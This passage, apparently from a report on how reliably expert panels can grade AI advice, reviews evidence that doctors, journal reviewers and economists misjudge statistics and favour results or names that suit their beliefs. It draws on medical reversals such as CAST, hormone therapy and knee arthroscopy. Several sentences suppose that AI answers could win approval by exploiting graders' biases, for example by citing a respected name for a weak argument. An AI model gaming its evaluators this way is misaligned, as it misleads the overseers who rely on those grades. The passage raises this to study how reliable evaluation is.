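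Most of the trainees strongly favoured screening before they read the scenario. They averaged 28 out of 35 when rating their agreement with statements such as "Screening cannot hurt anyone". Those with stronger beliefs knew somewhat less about screening statistics (a correlation of −0.21). But after the researchers controlled for this knowledge and for skill with numbers, prior beliefs no longer predicted how well the trainees understood the data. Their misunderstanding therefore looks more like a missing fact than a commitment to a theory, which is encouraging because a missing fact is easier to supply. Ordinary teaching may not supply it, though, since trainees who had taken a statistics course recommended screening less strongly but did not understand the data measurably better.

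In *Strengths and Gaps in Physicians' Risk Communication*, Petrova, Kostopoulou and colleagues (2018) asked 151 British family doctors the same three questions about proof. The table compares the share of correct answers in the three countries.

| Doctors | Better survival is not proof | Finding more cancers is not proof | Lower mortality in a randomised trial is proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| US primary care doctors (412) | 22% | 49% | 81% |
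| British family doctors (151) | 42% | 80% | 66% |
| Trainees in Lima (172) | 16% | 55% | 72% |

The British doctors were much better at rejecting the misleading statistics but worse at accepting the valid one. Some of them may have been reluctant to say that anything "proves" a test works. They may also have been unusually good with numbers, since only a third of the doctors invited started the survey and 40% of those who finished it got the top score on a numeracy test. Each extra point on that test was associated with 35% higher odds of answering the survival question correctly. The survival error was still the most common of the three mistakes in every group, and about half of the British doctors made it.

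Doctors may have picked up the error from medical journals. Gigerenzer and Wegwarth point to articles in three leading journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that presented survival rates as evidence for screening or for better cancer care. Few doctors seem to have learned why this is an error. Of the 65 German specialists, two could explain lead-time bias and none could explain overdiagnosis.

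### What doctors did with a correction

Wegwarth and colleagues tried to correct the error within their survey. After the survival figures, the doctors read a short note explaining that better survival does not prove that screening saves lives, and that only a randomised trial showing lower cancer mortality can. Three-quarters found the note helpful, but 29% said it made them more likely to recommend the test, and only 21% said less likely. After the mortality figures, they read a second note explaining the risk of overdiagnosis, in which preventing one death could mean diagnosing as many as 47 people unnecessarily. This note worked better, making 40% less likely to recommend that test, but it still made 23% more likely to recommend it.

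It is unclear why a warning about weak evidence would make anyone more enthusiastic. Perhaps some doctors took it as general information in favour of screening, or skimmed it at the end of a long series of questions. Whatever the reason, stating the correct principle did not reliably change the advice these doctors would give.

A later survey gave doctors the results of an actual trial. Wegwarth and Gigerenzer (2018), in *US gynecologists’ estimates and beliefs regarding ovarian cancer screening’s effectiveness*, questioned 401 gynaecologists about screening with ultrasound and a blood test. The trial included 78,216 women, and its results had come out in 2011, five years before the survey. About 3 in every 1,000 women died of ovarian cancer whether or not they were screened. Of every 1,000 women screened, 96 had a false alarm, and surgeons unnecessarily removed the ovaries of 32 of those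 96. The gynaecologists' professional college advised against screening women at average risk.

Nevertheless, 58% of the gynaecologists said they regularly recommended it to such women. Just over half believed it reduced deaths from ovarian cancer, and their average estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 women. That is seven times the number who die of the disease without screening, although a few very high estimates (the highest was 994) raised the average.

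The researchers then showed them a fact box, a table of what happened to women in the trial with and without screening, and asked whether it changed their estimates. It did for 207 of them, or 52%. Among those 207, the share who correctly said that screening prevented no deaths rose from 33% to 77%, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its harms fell from 60% to 30%. But even with the figures just provided, only 24% were roughly correct about how many women with false alarms lost their ovaries.

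The other 194 said that the evidence did not change their estimates, and the researchers did not question them again. The published totals imply that 94 of them had already given the correct answer about deaths, so had no need to change it, and that 100 had not. If all 194 would have repeated their first answers, the share of the whole sample that was right about deaths rose from 40% to 63%. That rise would be enough to turn a wrong majority into a right one in a large panel voting on that question.

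Experts can correct a shared error when shown the right evidence, at least briefly. Gynaecologists with more years in practice were more likely to revise their estimates, which counts against the idea that long experience makes such errors impossible to shift. But there was no control group, and the gynaecologists answered just after reading a table that contained the answers. The survey did not measure whether they remembered the figures a month later or stopped recommending the test. And 100 gynaecologists who had a wrong answer about deaths saw the trial's result and said that it changed nothing. Wegwarth (2023) argues that doctors' poor understanding of risk comes less from stable cognitive deficits than from how others present information to them, which fits the doctors who revised their estimates better than it fits these 100.

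Some gynaecologists also recommended the test for reasons that had little to do with the evidence. Of those who recommended it, 37% did not think that its benefits outweighed its harms. In *When evidence says no*, Wegwarth and Pashayan (2019) found that gynaecologists who recommended screening most often cited patients' expectations and fear of lawsuits, ahead of their belief that screening works. Correcting the belief that screening works won't do much to change the recommendations of doctors who never held it.

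### What this means for a panel

None of these studies tested AI advice. The doctors read bare figures about a test and said what they would do, whereas a panel grades an argument. Graders might be more critical of an argument than of figures, or a fluent explanation might make the same figures more convincing. An AI answer may mention mortality and harms alongside survival, and the German results suggest that doctors would then be less impressed by the survival rate. The surveys date from 2016 or earlier, so doctors may understand the statistics better now.

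If the answers do carry over, a panel of US primary care doctors would probably give a high score to an AI answer that recommended a test because of its survival figures, outvoting the few members who saw the flaw. A British panel of nine would be much harder to predict, because about four members would see it. The doctors' specialty matters too. *Motivators of Inappropriate Ovarian Cancer Screening* surveyed doctors who had arranged ovarian screening for women in a study of familial breast cancer. Among those who replied, 46% of the family doctors thought the screening was useful, compared with 17% of the gynaecologists.

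The question the panel answers could matter as much as who sits on it. A gynaecologist who knows that ovarian screening prevents no deaths, but recommends it for fear of a lawsuit, may give a high mark to an AI answer that also recommends it. The same gynaecologist would mark the answer wrong if asked only whether its claim that screening prevents deaths is true.

Giving the panel a fact box would probably help, but it requires a completed trial. The ovarian trial was published five years before the gynaecologists took the survey, so its results were available. Panels often grade advice on questions that no trial has answered. In those cases, graders can be given at most a general warning about the kind of evidence the advice relies on. After reading a similar warning about survival rates, more doctors favoured the test than opposed it.

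## Controlled experiments: reviewers and economists judging work that fits their views

The doctors who preferred survival statistics to mortality statistics were also comparing very different numbers. In experiments on journal reviewers, researchers avoid this problem by writing one paper, changing only its results or its authors' names, and sending the versions to different reviewers at random. Reviewing a paper is also more like grading AI advice than answering a survey is.

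### The same experiment with opposite results

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) tested behaviourists, psychologists who explain behaviour largely by rewards and punishments. Critics at the time argued that rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop, which behaviourists almost uniformly denied. Mahoney wrote a short paper about a fictitious experiment in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles, and researchers later watched how much they played with the puzzles without a prize. He asked 75 guest reviewers of a journal that championed behaviourism to assess the paper for a book, and 67 did.

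Some reviewers read that the rewarded children stayed interested, which fit behaviourist views, and others read that they lost interest. Mahoney made the unwelcome version by swapping the rewarded group's data with a comparison group's, so its result was as clear as the welcome one. Another group of reviewers saw no results. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What reviewers scored | Welcome result | Unwelcome result | No results shown |
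|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Presentation of the data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Reviewers scored the methods 1.8 points lower when the result was unwelcome, although the methods were the same in every version. One reviewer of the welcome version found "little to criticize", while a reviewer of the unwelcome one saw "so many problems with this paper, it is difficult to decide where to begin". Only 12 reviewers read the welcome version and 14 the unwelcome one, and their scores varied widely, so the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to about 3.6 points.

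A misprint gave Mahoney another, unplanned test. The methods section described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table listed 12 children. Three of the 12 reviewers who read the welcome result pointed out the contradiction, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the unwelcome one. A gap at least this large would arise by chance just under 5% of the time.

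Five of the 14 reviewers who saw no results noticed the misprint, although they had only one clue to it instead of two. That is closer to the rate for the welcome version, which drew about equally favourable recommendations. The difference may therefore come from reviewers reading the unwelcome paper with unusual care, and the welcome one with only ordinary care. If panels do the same, they will underrate correct advice that contradicts their beliefs more than they overrate wrong advice that supports those beliefs. The groups are too small to settle this. Mahoney gave two more groups ambiguous results, and the reviewers whose version drew the welcome conclusion caught the misprint more often (seven of 13, against four of 14), though both groups disliked the paper.

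The behaviourists also disagreed widely about the methods. They had predicted that their agreement would be 0.69, but it was 0.03. So members of a profession can lean the same way on average while their individual ratings look almost random. Mahoney warned that training reviewers to agree more would not necessarily make them less biased.

### Believers and sceptics

Mahoney inferred his reviewers' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, compared people whose beliefs differed. In one study, advanced graduate students in the sciences judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with what they already believed, and the effect was larger among students with stronger beliefs.

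In the other study, Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, who investigate claims of telepathy and similar powers, and 131 sceptics. About 74 and 39 replied. Each read about an invented telepathy experiment in which a "receiver" tried to identify what a "sender" in another place was looking at. Koehler varied whether the experiment succeeded and how well its designers had guarded against mistakes and cheating, for example by separating the two people properly. Ersby (2013) recounts in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* that both camps gave better ratings to experiments whose results suited them. The tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

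If an organisation had convened a panel from either camp, the score would therefore have depended partly on which camp it chose. These two groups are more committed to a single answer than most professions are, because Koehler found them through organisations devoted to one side of a dispute. But people who don't belong to a camp can also judge methods by results. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to state a belief about a study's outcome before reading the report. The participants rated the methods more positively when the outcome confirmed their belief.

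Koehler found a larger effect on general judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, than on specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. A rubric of narrow, factual questions may therefore leave less room for bias than one overall mark. But separate headings alone are not enough. Among Mahoney's reviewers who saw clear results, the methods scores and final recommendations correlated at 0.94, so those who disliked the paper seem to have marked it down on both.

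### Five planted errors

Emerson and colleagues (2010) ran a much larger experiment and planted the errors themselves. They wrote up a fictitious trial of antibiotics for patients having a joint replacement or spine surgery. Every patient received a dose before the operation, and half continued on antibiotics for another 24 hours. One approach worked better in one version of the paper, while there was no clear difference in the other. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that surgeons were still debating which approach to use, so either result would have mattered to patients. Both versions contained the same five subtle errors in the same places.

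The researchers sent one of the two versions to each of 238 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned a review. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publishing it, compared with 80.0% for the no-difference version. Reviewers of the positive version also gave the identical methods a higher score (8.24 against 7.53) and found fewer of the five errors (an average of 0.41 against 0.85).

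Both groups missed most of the errors. If every error were equally hard to spot and reviewers worked independently, a panel of three would catch any given error about 23% of the time in the positive paper and 43% of the time in the other. Liking the result roughly halves the chance of catching a mistake, but a panel that dislikes the result would still miss more than half of them.

The experiment tested whether reviewers favour positive findings in general. Emerson and colleagues did not measure which antibiotic regimen each reviewer preferred, so the experiment did not test whether reviewers favour their own opinions. A preference for positive findings could itself be a shared bias, and AI advice could exploit it by recommending a treatment when the evidence suggests the treatment makes no difference.

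The bias also differed between the two journals. According to Science News, 98% of the reviewers for *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* recommended the positive version and 71% the other. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Records of real submissions are more reassuring. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) examined papers submitted to the first journal and found that it accepted positive and non-positive studies at similar rates. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* also reports no significant difference. After adjustment for quality and other characteristics, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive studies, but the 95% interval of 0.87 to 1.96 is consistent with either no bias or considerable bias.

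Acceptance rates for real submissions can hide reviewers' bias, because authors choose what to submit. If they submit a study with no clear effect only when it is unusually good, equal acceptance rates would mean that reviewers hold such studies to a higher standard. An experiment avoids this problem by having reviewers judge otherwise identical papers. But a reviewer's recommendation is not the final decision, and an editor may correct for the bias.

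### Later experiments on null results

Economists also mark down studies that find no effect. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2024) showed researchers descriptions of economics studies that differed only in whether they had found a large, statistically significant effect or a null result. According to VoxEU's *Null result penalty*, the researchers thought a null result lowered a study's chance of publication by 14.1 percentage points, from about 57% to 43%, and they rated the quality of null-result studies 37% of a standard deviation lower. The gap in Mahoney's methods scores was larger, at about 80% of a standard deviation, but it came from a far smaller sample.

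Chopra and colleagues found that PhD students and journal editors penalized null results by a similar amount, so years of judging papers did not seem to reduce the penalty. It was larger when experts predicted a large effect, which suggests that raters' expectations matter as well as a general preference for positive findings. The economists also thought null results were less precisely estimated, even when the precision was the same.

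*Metascience on Peer Review* describes a field experiment in psychology that varied a study's originality and the statistical significance of its main result. Discover notes that the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects, including one from 1982 at a psychology journal and one from 2010 at a medical journal. The early experiments may therefore exaggerate the bias, as often happens when samples are small and striking results attract the most attention.

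### The name on a statement

A panel may also be influenced by whom an answer cites. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested this by asking 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. Without telling the participants, Javdani and Chang randomised the name attached to each statement. Some saw the name of a mainstream economist, some saw that of a less mainstream or non-mainstream economist with a different ideology, and others saw no name.

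The economists agreed significantly less with the same statements when they were attributed to sources outside the mainstream. Yet Javdani and Chang report, in a passage quoted in Tax Research UK's *The economic mainstream is biased* (2019), that 82% of the economists said one should judge a statement only by its content. This suggests that an AI answer could win economists' approval by attributing a weak argument to a respected name. The experiment doesn't show that they would approve a false claim, because the statements it used have no agreed right answer. The economists may have been too trusting of the mainstream, too suspicious of its critics, or both.

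Author prestige can raise reviewers' ratings without making them miss more errors. HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts* describes a trial in which 119 reviewers read the same paper with or without the names of its prestigious authors and their institutions. Of those who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. Those who saw them also rated the methods higher, but both groups found about the same number of errors. By contrast, Emerson and colleagues found that a favoured result changed both the ratings and the number of errors found.

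More ordinary signs of status seem to matter less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated abstracts that differed only in the author's country and university. The experiment found little sign that either affected the ratings. The scientists read only abstracts, and readers can infer much less about an author's views from a university than from the name of a famous economist.

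### Sokal's hoax

The best-known case of experts accepting nonsense that suited them is a hoax rather than a controlled experiment. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, an American journal of cultural studies. It claimed that physical reality is fundamentally a social and linguistic construct and that quantum gravity supports progressive politics. He then announced that he had filled it with deliberate errors. He had written it to flatter the editors' political views and their doubts about the authority of science, and padded it with admiring quotations from thinkers they respected.

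We don't know that the editors published Sokal's error-filled article because it flattered their views. *Social Text* did not send articles to outside reviewers at the time, so no physicist checked the claims. The editors may also have wanted a contribution from a real physicist enough to overlook its faults. To separate these explanations, Sokal would have needed to send comparable journals a second article with the same errors and the opposite politics. He would also have needed more than one decision on each version, since one acceptance can't show how often editors make this mistake. Sokal later wrote that not much follows from the mere fact that the journal published his parody.

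### When it is reasonable to doubt a surprising result

So far, these results look like evidence of prejudice, but a surprising result is itself a reason to suspect that a study went wrong. Suppose a reviewer thinks that 70% of studies are sound. A sound study reaches the right conclusion 95% of the time, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. If the reviewer holds a belief with probability $p$, the chance that a sound study will support it is $s = 0.95p + 0.05(1-p)$. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a study supporting the belief is sound is

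$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{supports}) = \frac{0.7s}{0.7s + 0.3 \times 0.5}$$

For a study that contradicts the belief, $1-s$ replaces $s$. The table shows how much the result alone should change the reviewer's opinion of the same methods.

| Reviewer's confidence in the belief | Chance the study is sound if it supports the belief | Chance the study is sound if it contradicts the belief |
|---|---|---|
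| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 40% |
| 99% | 81% | 22% |

A reviewer who is 90% sure of something should therefore think a supporting study twice as likely to be sound as a contradicting one, even if both describe the same methods. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Ricochet's *Halloween Horror* quotes, applied similar reasoning to telepathy. He did not rule it out, but he thought deception more likely, so more sensational data made him more suspicious. Koehler also concluded that a Bayesian analysis might justify the pattern in his own results. MacCoun (1998), reviewing research on bias in the use of evidence, accepts that biased interpretations are sometimes defensible, as long as people state the conditions that make them defensible.

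This defence covers more of Mahoney's results than it may seem to. Behaviourists who were confident that rewards do no harm had reason to suspect hidden flaws in a study that found otherwise, to score its methods lower and to search it more closely. A reviewer with one free evening will probably find more mistakes by spending it on the paper that looks wrong. This strategy justifies the extra searching, but it doesn't justify concluding that the other paper is better because it seems to have fewer mistakes. A reviewer who has barely looked for errors should allow for the ones they probably missed.

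The defence is weaker for the antibiotic trial. Surgeons were still debating the question, so a finding of no difference should not have surprised them much. A Bayesian could reply that careless trials often miss real effects, so a null result is slightly suspicious. That might justify some of the gap in the methods scores. It can't justify recommending the positive version more often because reviewers missed errors in it, since both versions contained the same errors.

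The economists' judgement of precision is the hardest to defend. A surprising result can suggest a flaw that the paper doesn't mention, so doubting the whole study might be reasonable. But the precision of the estimate was known and was the same in both versions, so judging it to be less precise was a mistake.

Javdani and Chang tested a Bayesian explanation of their results, in which economists used the names only as evidence about the quality of a statement. If that were so, changing the name should plausibly have affected their confidence, but it did not. Specialists in the relevant area should have relied less on the names, because they could judge the content themselves, but the effect on them was similar. The effect also differed substantially with economists' political orientation. These findings count against the idea that economists with the same information drew the same sensible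 conclusion from a name. They don't entirely rule out that economists on the left and right honestly disagree about which authors are reliable.

Reviewers who reason well from their beliefs can still do harm when they decide what other people see. A reviewer who is 90% sure of a belief should become about 67% sure after one contrary study and about 32% sure after two. But suppose that a journal publishes only the studies its reviewers think are probably sound, and that every reviewer is 90% sure of the same false belief. About four in five of the studies it receives will contradict the belief. The reviewers will reject all of these, because they will give each one only a 40% chance of being sound, and readers will see only studies that support the belief. A panel that screened AI answers in the same way would pass the wrong answers and reject the correct ones.

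## Historical record: practices that professions endorsed and later abandoned

Researchers wrote the flawed papers used in the experiments on reviewers, but the history of medicine contains errors that nobody planted, because doctors have often adopted treatments before testing them properly. Researchers call it a medical reversal when a better study finds that a practice already in use works no better than an earlier or lesser alternative.

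### Counting reversals

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 articles reporting randomised trials of a medical practice. Of these, 1,373 tested new practices, meaning those that doctors used only in research. In another 1,229, an established practice succeeded or the result was inconclusive. In the remaining 415, an established practice failed. For each of these failures, they looked for a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question. They dropped 19 practices because a review contradicted the trial, and counted the other 396 as reversals.

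Two people classified each article separately, a third settled any dispute they could not resolve, and four physicians checked every reversal. A practice counted as established if guidelines recommended it or if there was proof that doctors used it outside trials. The journal's peer reviewers asked whether this was too permissive, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues conceded that a practice's use could range from "some use to near total use". Some of the 396 practices may therefore never have had the support of most doctors.

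The evidence against the practices also varies. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no review. A trial could count as a reversal just because it failed to show a statistically significant benefit. For example, the list includes regular mammograms for women in their forties, based on a trial that estimated that screening reduced breast cancer deaths by 17%, with a 95% interval from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. That result does not prove that screening these women is useless. Another entry, on the sleeping pill zopiclone, rests on a trial in which 16 people took the drug and 12 took a placebo.

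*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), an earlier review, covered ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40.2%) reversed it and 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it. The later review had a lower reversal rate, about 24% of 1,644 trials of established practices. The two reviews covered different journals and years, and the earlier one was not limited to randomised trials.

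Neither figure measures the share of medical practices that don't work, because researchers mostly test an established practice when somebody doubts it, and leading journals may prefer results that overturn one. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices and 100 of them don't work. If researchers test 80 of those, along with 100 of the 900 that do work, 44% of the tests will end in a reversal even though only 10% of the practices don't work.

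The selection could also hide errors, because people have little reason to test a practice that everyone trusts. The New York Times' *Why doctors offer treatments that may not help* (2019) notes that routine treatments often go for years without rigorous testing. Harris and Buchbinder, in *How doctors are betraying the Hippocratic oath*, cite an estimate that about 30% of medical care is ineffective and another 10% harmful. Those are percentages of the care patients receive rather than of the practices doctors use, so the reversal counts can't confirm or refute them.

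Many of the reversed practices had a plausible mechanism. Some doctors treated colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver by delivering chemotherapy straight into the liver's artery, expecting more of the drug to reach the tumours and less to reach the rest of the body. Tumours did shrink more. But in the trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues list, median survival was 14.7 months with this method and 14.8 months with ordinary chemotherapy. An AI recommending the method could have described the mechanism correctly and still been wrong about whether patients would live longer.

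### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Those with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors reasoned that suppressing the beats with drugs would prevent deaths. The treatment also appeared to work, because portable recorders showed that the extra beats had gone. The Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* notes that doctors prescribed the drugs without verified evidence that they reduced sudden death.

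Official advice was more cautious than practice. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the cardiologist James Maloney (1989) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Many patients with extra beats had no symptoms, but doctors widely used the drugs to suppress benign beats. Advertisements in medical journals played down the risk of the drugs themselves causing dangerous rhythms. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide.

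Cardiologists were not unanimous, though. In a survey from around that time, about half of the 252 US cardiologists who replied said they gave drugs for irregular rhythms to patients like those in the later trial. Only a quarter of those invited replied. The most common first choice for new patients was a beta blocker, a different type of drug that does improve survival after a heart attack.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored that trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). An institute summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes a pilot study of 500 patients that looked for drugs able to suppress the beats safely. CAST began enrolling patients in 1987 to test whether suppressing the beats saved lives. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), patients first tried the drugs, and only the 75% whose extra beats responded were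 then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo, so the main comparison tested the drugs on people for whom they appeared to be working.

The investigators expected the drugs to help. According to *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, they planned a one-tailed statistical test, which would look only for a benefit. The board monitoring patients' safety asked for stronger evidence before anyone declared a benefit. In April 1989 the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, because 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo.

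NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%) over an average of ten months. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until the board recommended stopping that too.

A cardiologist could not easily have noticed this in their own practice. One who treated 40 such patients would have seen about three deaths in ten months instead of one or two, with no untreated group for comparison. Cardiologists knew the drugs could do harm. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, a survey with 65 respondents, found that 98% had seen drugs of this kind make a patient's rhythm worse. But they had no way to weigh those cases against the deaths they believed they were preventing.

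Many doctors were angry, partly because they and their patients learned of the results from newspapers and television. Maloney listed the adequacy of the trial's design among the open questions, and doubted that the full scientific report would settle the controversy. But he also wrote that doctors should not treat the disappearance of extra beats as proof that a drug works. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) later more firmly advised doctors to abandon treatment aimed only at suppressing such beats.

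Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, found that sales of this class of drug fell by 75% after the CAST results, while sales of the broader group it belonged to fell by only 12% in the following year. CAST had not tested most of that broader group, but Maloney pointed out that no comparable trial had shown that those drugs improved survival.

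Anderson and colleagues were responding to the claim in a book, *Deadly Medicine*, that the new drugs had killed as many people as a war. They found that coronary death rates fell steadily through the 1980s, even as sales of the drugs grew, and calculated that the data ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. National death rates are a crude measure of the drugs' effect, but the analysis is a reason not to multiply the death rate in CAST by the 200,000 people on the drugs, many of whom were not like the trial's patients.

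Some cardiologists now think that the profession applies the warning against flecainide too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended it to heart conditions that CAST never studied. If that is right, experts could now approve an AI answer that repeated the broader warning because they already believe it, just as they might have approved the opposite advice in 1987.

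We can only infer how a panel of cardiologists in 1987 would have graded an AI that recommended flecainide to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. The survey suggests that they would have disagreed about whether to prescribe anything, and that some who favoured treatment would have preferred a beta blocker. Most would probably have found the AI's reasoning sound. Probably none would have warned that the drug could more than double the death rate, since even the investigators had planned their trial to look for a benefit.

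### Hormones to prevent heart disease

Doctors had more evidence for hormone therapy. Heart attacks are uncommon before the menopause, and oestrogen improves cholesterol levels. In studies that followed large numbers of women, those who took hormones after the menopause had much less heart disease than the others. Herrera-Perez and colleagues recount that research in the 1970s linked oestrogen taken alone to cancer of the womb lining. Doctors then added a second hormone to counter that risk, and by the 1990s hormone therapy was among the most commonly prescribed medicines.

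In 1992 the American College of Physicians, a leading professional body, advised that women with coronary heart disease, or at increased risk of it, were likely to benefit from hormone therapy.

Two large trials contradicted this advice. The Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study, published in 1998, randomly assigned 2,763 women with heart disease to hormones or placebo. After about four years, 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo had had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. The Women's Health Initiative then tested the same combination of hormones in 16,608 mostly healthy women and stopped that part of the trial in 2002, after about five years. The rate of coronary events was 37 per 10,000 women a year on hormones and 30 on placebo. The hormones also increased strokes and breast cancer but reduced hip fractures.

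The earlier studies went wrong largely because women chose whether to take hormones. Those who did tended to be healthier, better educated and better off, and researchers had not fully adjusted for these differences. As with the mistake about five-year survival, the figures were real but the comparison was unfair.

Prescriptions fell steeply after 2002, and professional bodies stopped recommending hormones to prevent heart disease. The investigators' later overview found a complicated pattern of risks and benefits and advised against using hormones to prevent chronic disease. But the debate continued, because the women in the second trial were 63 on average and some researchers think hormones act differently in women who start soon after menopause. A 2015 systematic review found no effect on deaths overall. The trials did not overturn the use of hormones to relieve menopausal symptoms.

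In 1995, a panel of gynaecologists or general physicians would probably have given a very high score to an AI that recommended hormones to a woman at high risk of heart disease. This is also an inference, but a safer one than the inference about flecainide, because the advice would have matched official guidance. Adding epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, might not have helped, because they had produced much of the favourable evidence and many of them believed it. The most useful extra member would have been someone, from any profession, who distrusted all comparisons between people who chose a treatment and people who did not.

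### Keyhole surgery for arthritic knees

Osteoarthritis of the knee wears away the cartilage and makes the joint painful. In a procedure called arthroscopy, surgeons can insert a camera and instruments through small cuts, wash out the joint and trim rough or loose tissue. The idea is easy to grasp because the surgeon can see debris and remove it. In studies without a comparison group, about half of the patients reported less pain afterwards. But people tend to agree to surgery when their pain is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway.

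Surgeons showed their approval mainly by performing these operations, an estimated 650,000 or more a year in the United States by the late 1990s.

Bruce Moseley, an orthopaedic surgeon in Houston, and his colleagues tested the operation against a sham. They randomly assigned 180 patients to a washout, a washout with trimming, or a sham in which Moseley made the cuts but put no instruments into the joint. Patients did not know which they had received. The results, published in 2002, showed that neither real operation relieved pain better than the sham at any point over two years.

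Critics objected that one surgeon had done all the operations, that most of the patients were male veterans, and that surgery might still help people whose knees locked or caught. A Canadian trial published in 2008 addressed some of these objections and found that adding surgery to physiotherapy and medication brought no further benefit. That year the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons recommended against washing out or trimming knees whose main problem was osteoarthritis, but its advice did not cover patients who also had a torn meniscus, one of the cartilage pads that cushion the joint.

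Such tears are common in arthritic knees, so this exception covered many people. Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 465,000 meniscus operations a year in the United States. They count surgery for these patients as a reversal because of METEOR, a trial published in 2013 that compared it with physical therapy. After six months the two groups differed by 2.4 points on a measure of physical function, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 6.5, which is consistent with no difference. But about 30% of the patients assigned to physical therapy had the operation within those six months. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for trying physical therapy first than for surgery being useless, and a later systematic review still included a call for research into which patients benefit.

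A panel of orthopaedic surgeons in 2000 would probably have approved of an AI that recommended arthroscopy for a painful arthritic knee after painkillers had failed. The main evidence for this is the number of operations, which is imperfect because it shows what the surgeons who operated believed but little about those who advised against surgery. Doctors who treat arthritis without operating might have scored the advice lower.

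### Textbook advice and the evidence of its time

In these three cases, the decisive trial came after the profession had endorsed the practice. In 1992 Elliott Antman and colleagues, in *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations of clinical experts*, examined how well experts had used trials that already existed. They arranged the randomised trials of heart attack treatments by date and recalculated the combined result after each new trial. They then compared these results with what textbook chapters and review articles had recommended in the same years.

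The experts erred in both directions. By the early 1970s, the combined trials had shown that clot-dissolving drugs reduced deaths, but most experts didn't recommend them for routine use until more than a decade later. Meanwhile, many kept recommending lidocaine to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, although the trials had never shown that it reduced deaths.

The case for lidocaine was much like the case for flecainide. *Assumptions and the CAST Trial*, a CHI Health hospital blog post, describes how belief in lidocaine led to belief in newer drugs. If lidocaine suppressed extra beats and was good for patients, the reasoning went, newer drugs that suppressed them better must be better still.

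Like panel members, textbook authors decide what counts as good advice. A panel of these authors in 1980 would probably have marked down an AI that recommended clot-dissolving drugs for every suitable patient and approved one that recommended lidocaine, even though the first AI followed the trials more closely.

Missing information may explain these errors better than attachment to a theory. In the 1970s nobody could search the medical literature easily, and few doctors had seen trials combined in this way. Many early trials of clot-dissolving drugs were too small to be convincing alone, and the drugs can cause serious bleeding. Antman and colleagues concluded that experts needed better databases and statistical methods, and did not blame stubbornness. This suggests that a summary of the trials would have improved many recommendations.

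### False signs of arson

For decades, many fire investigators were taught that certain marks in a burnt building proved somebody had poured petrol or another fuel. A web of fine cracks in window glass supposedly meant that the fire had heated unusually fast, and irregular patches of deep burning on a floor that fuel had pooled there. These rules came from experience and training manuals, not from experiments, and a colleague who gave a second opinion had usually learned the same ones.

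After a house fire in Texas killed three children in 1991, an assistant fire chief and a deputy state fire marshal both concluded that it was arson, partly because of marks like these. A jury convicted the children's father, Cameron Todd Willingham, and the state executed him in 2004. Fire scientists who later reviewed the case, including one hired by the state's forensic science commission, found no scientific basis for concluding that the fire was arson. Their reviews show that the two investigators' agreement was weak evidence of arson, though they don't establish how the fire began.

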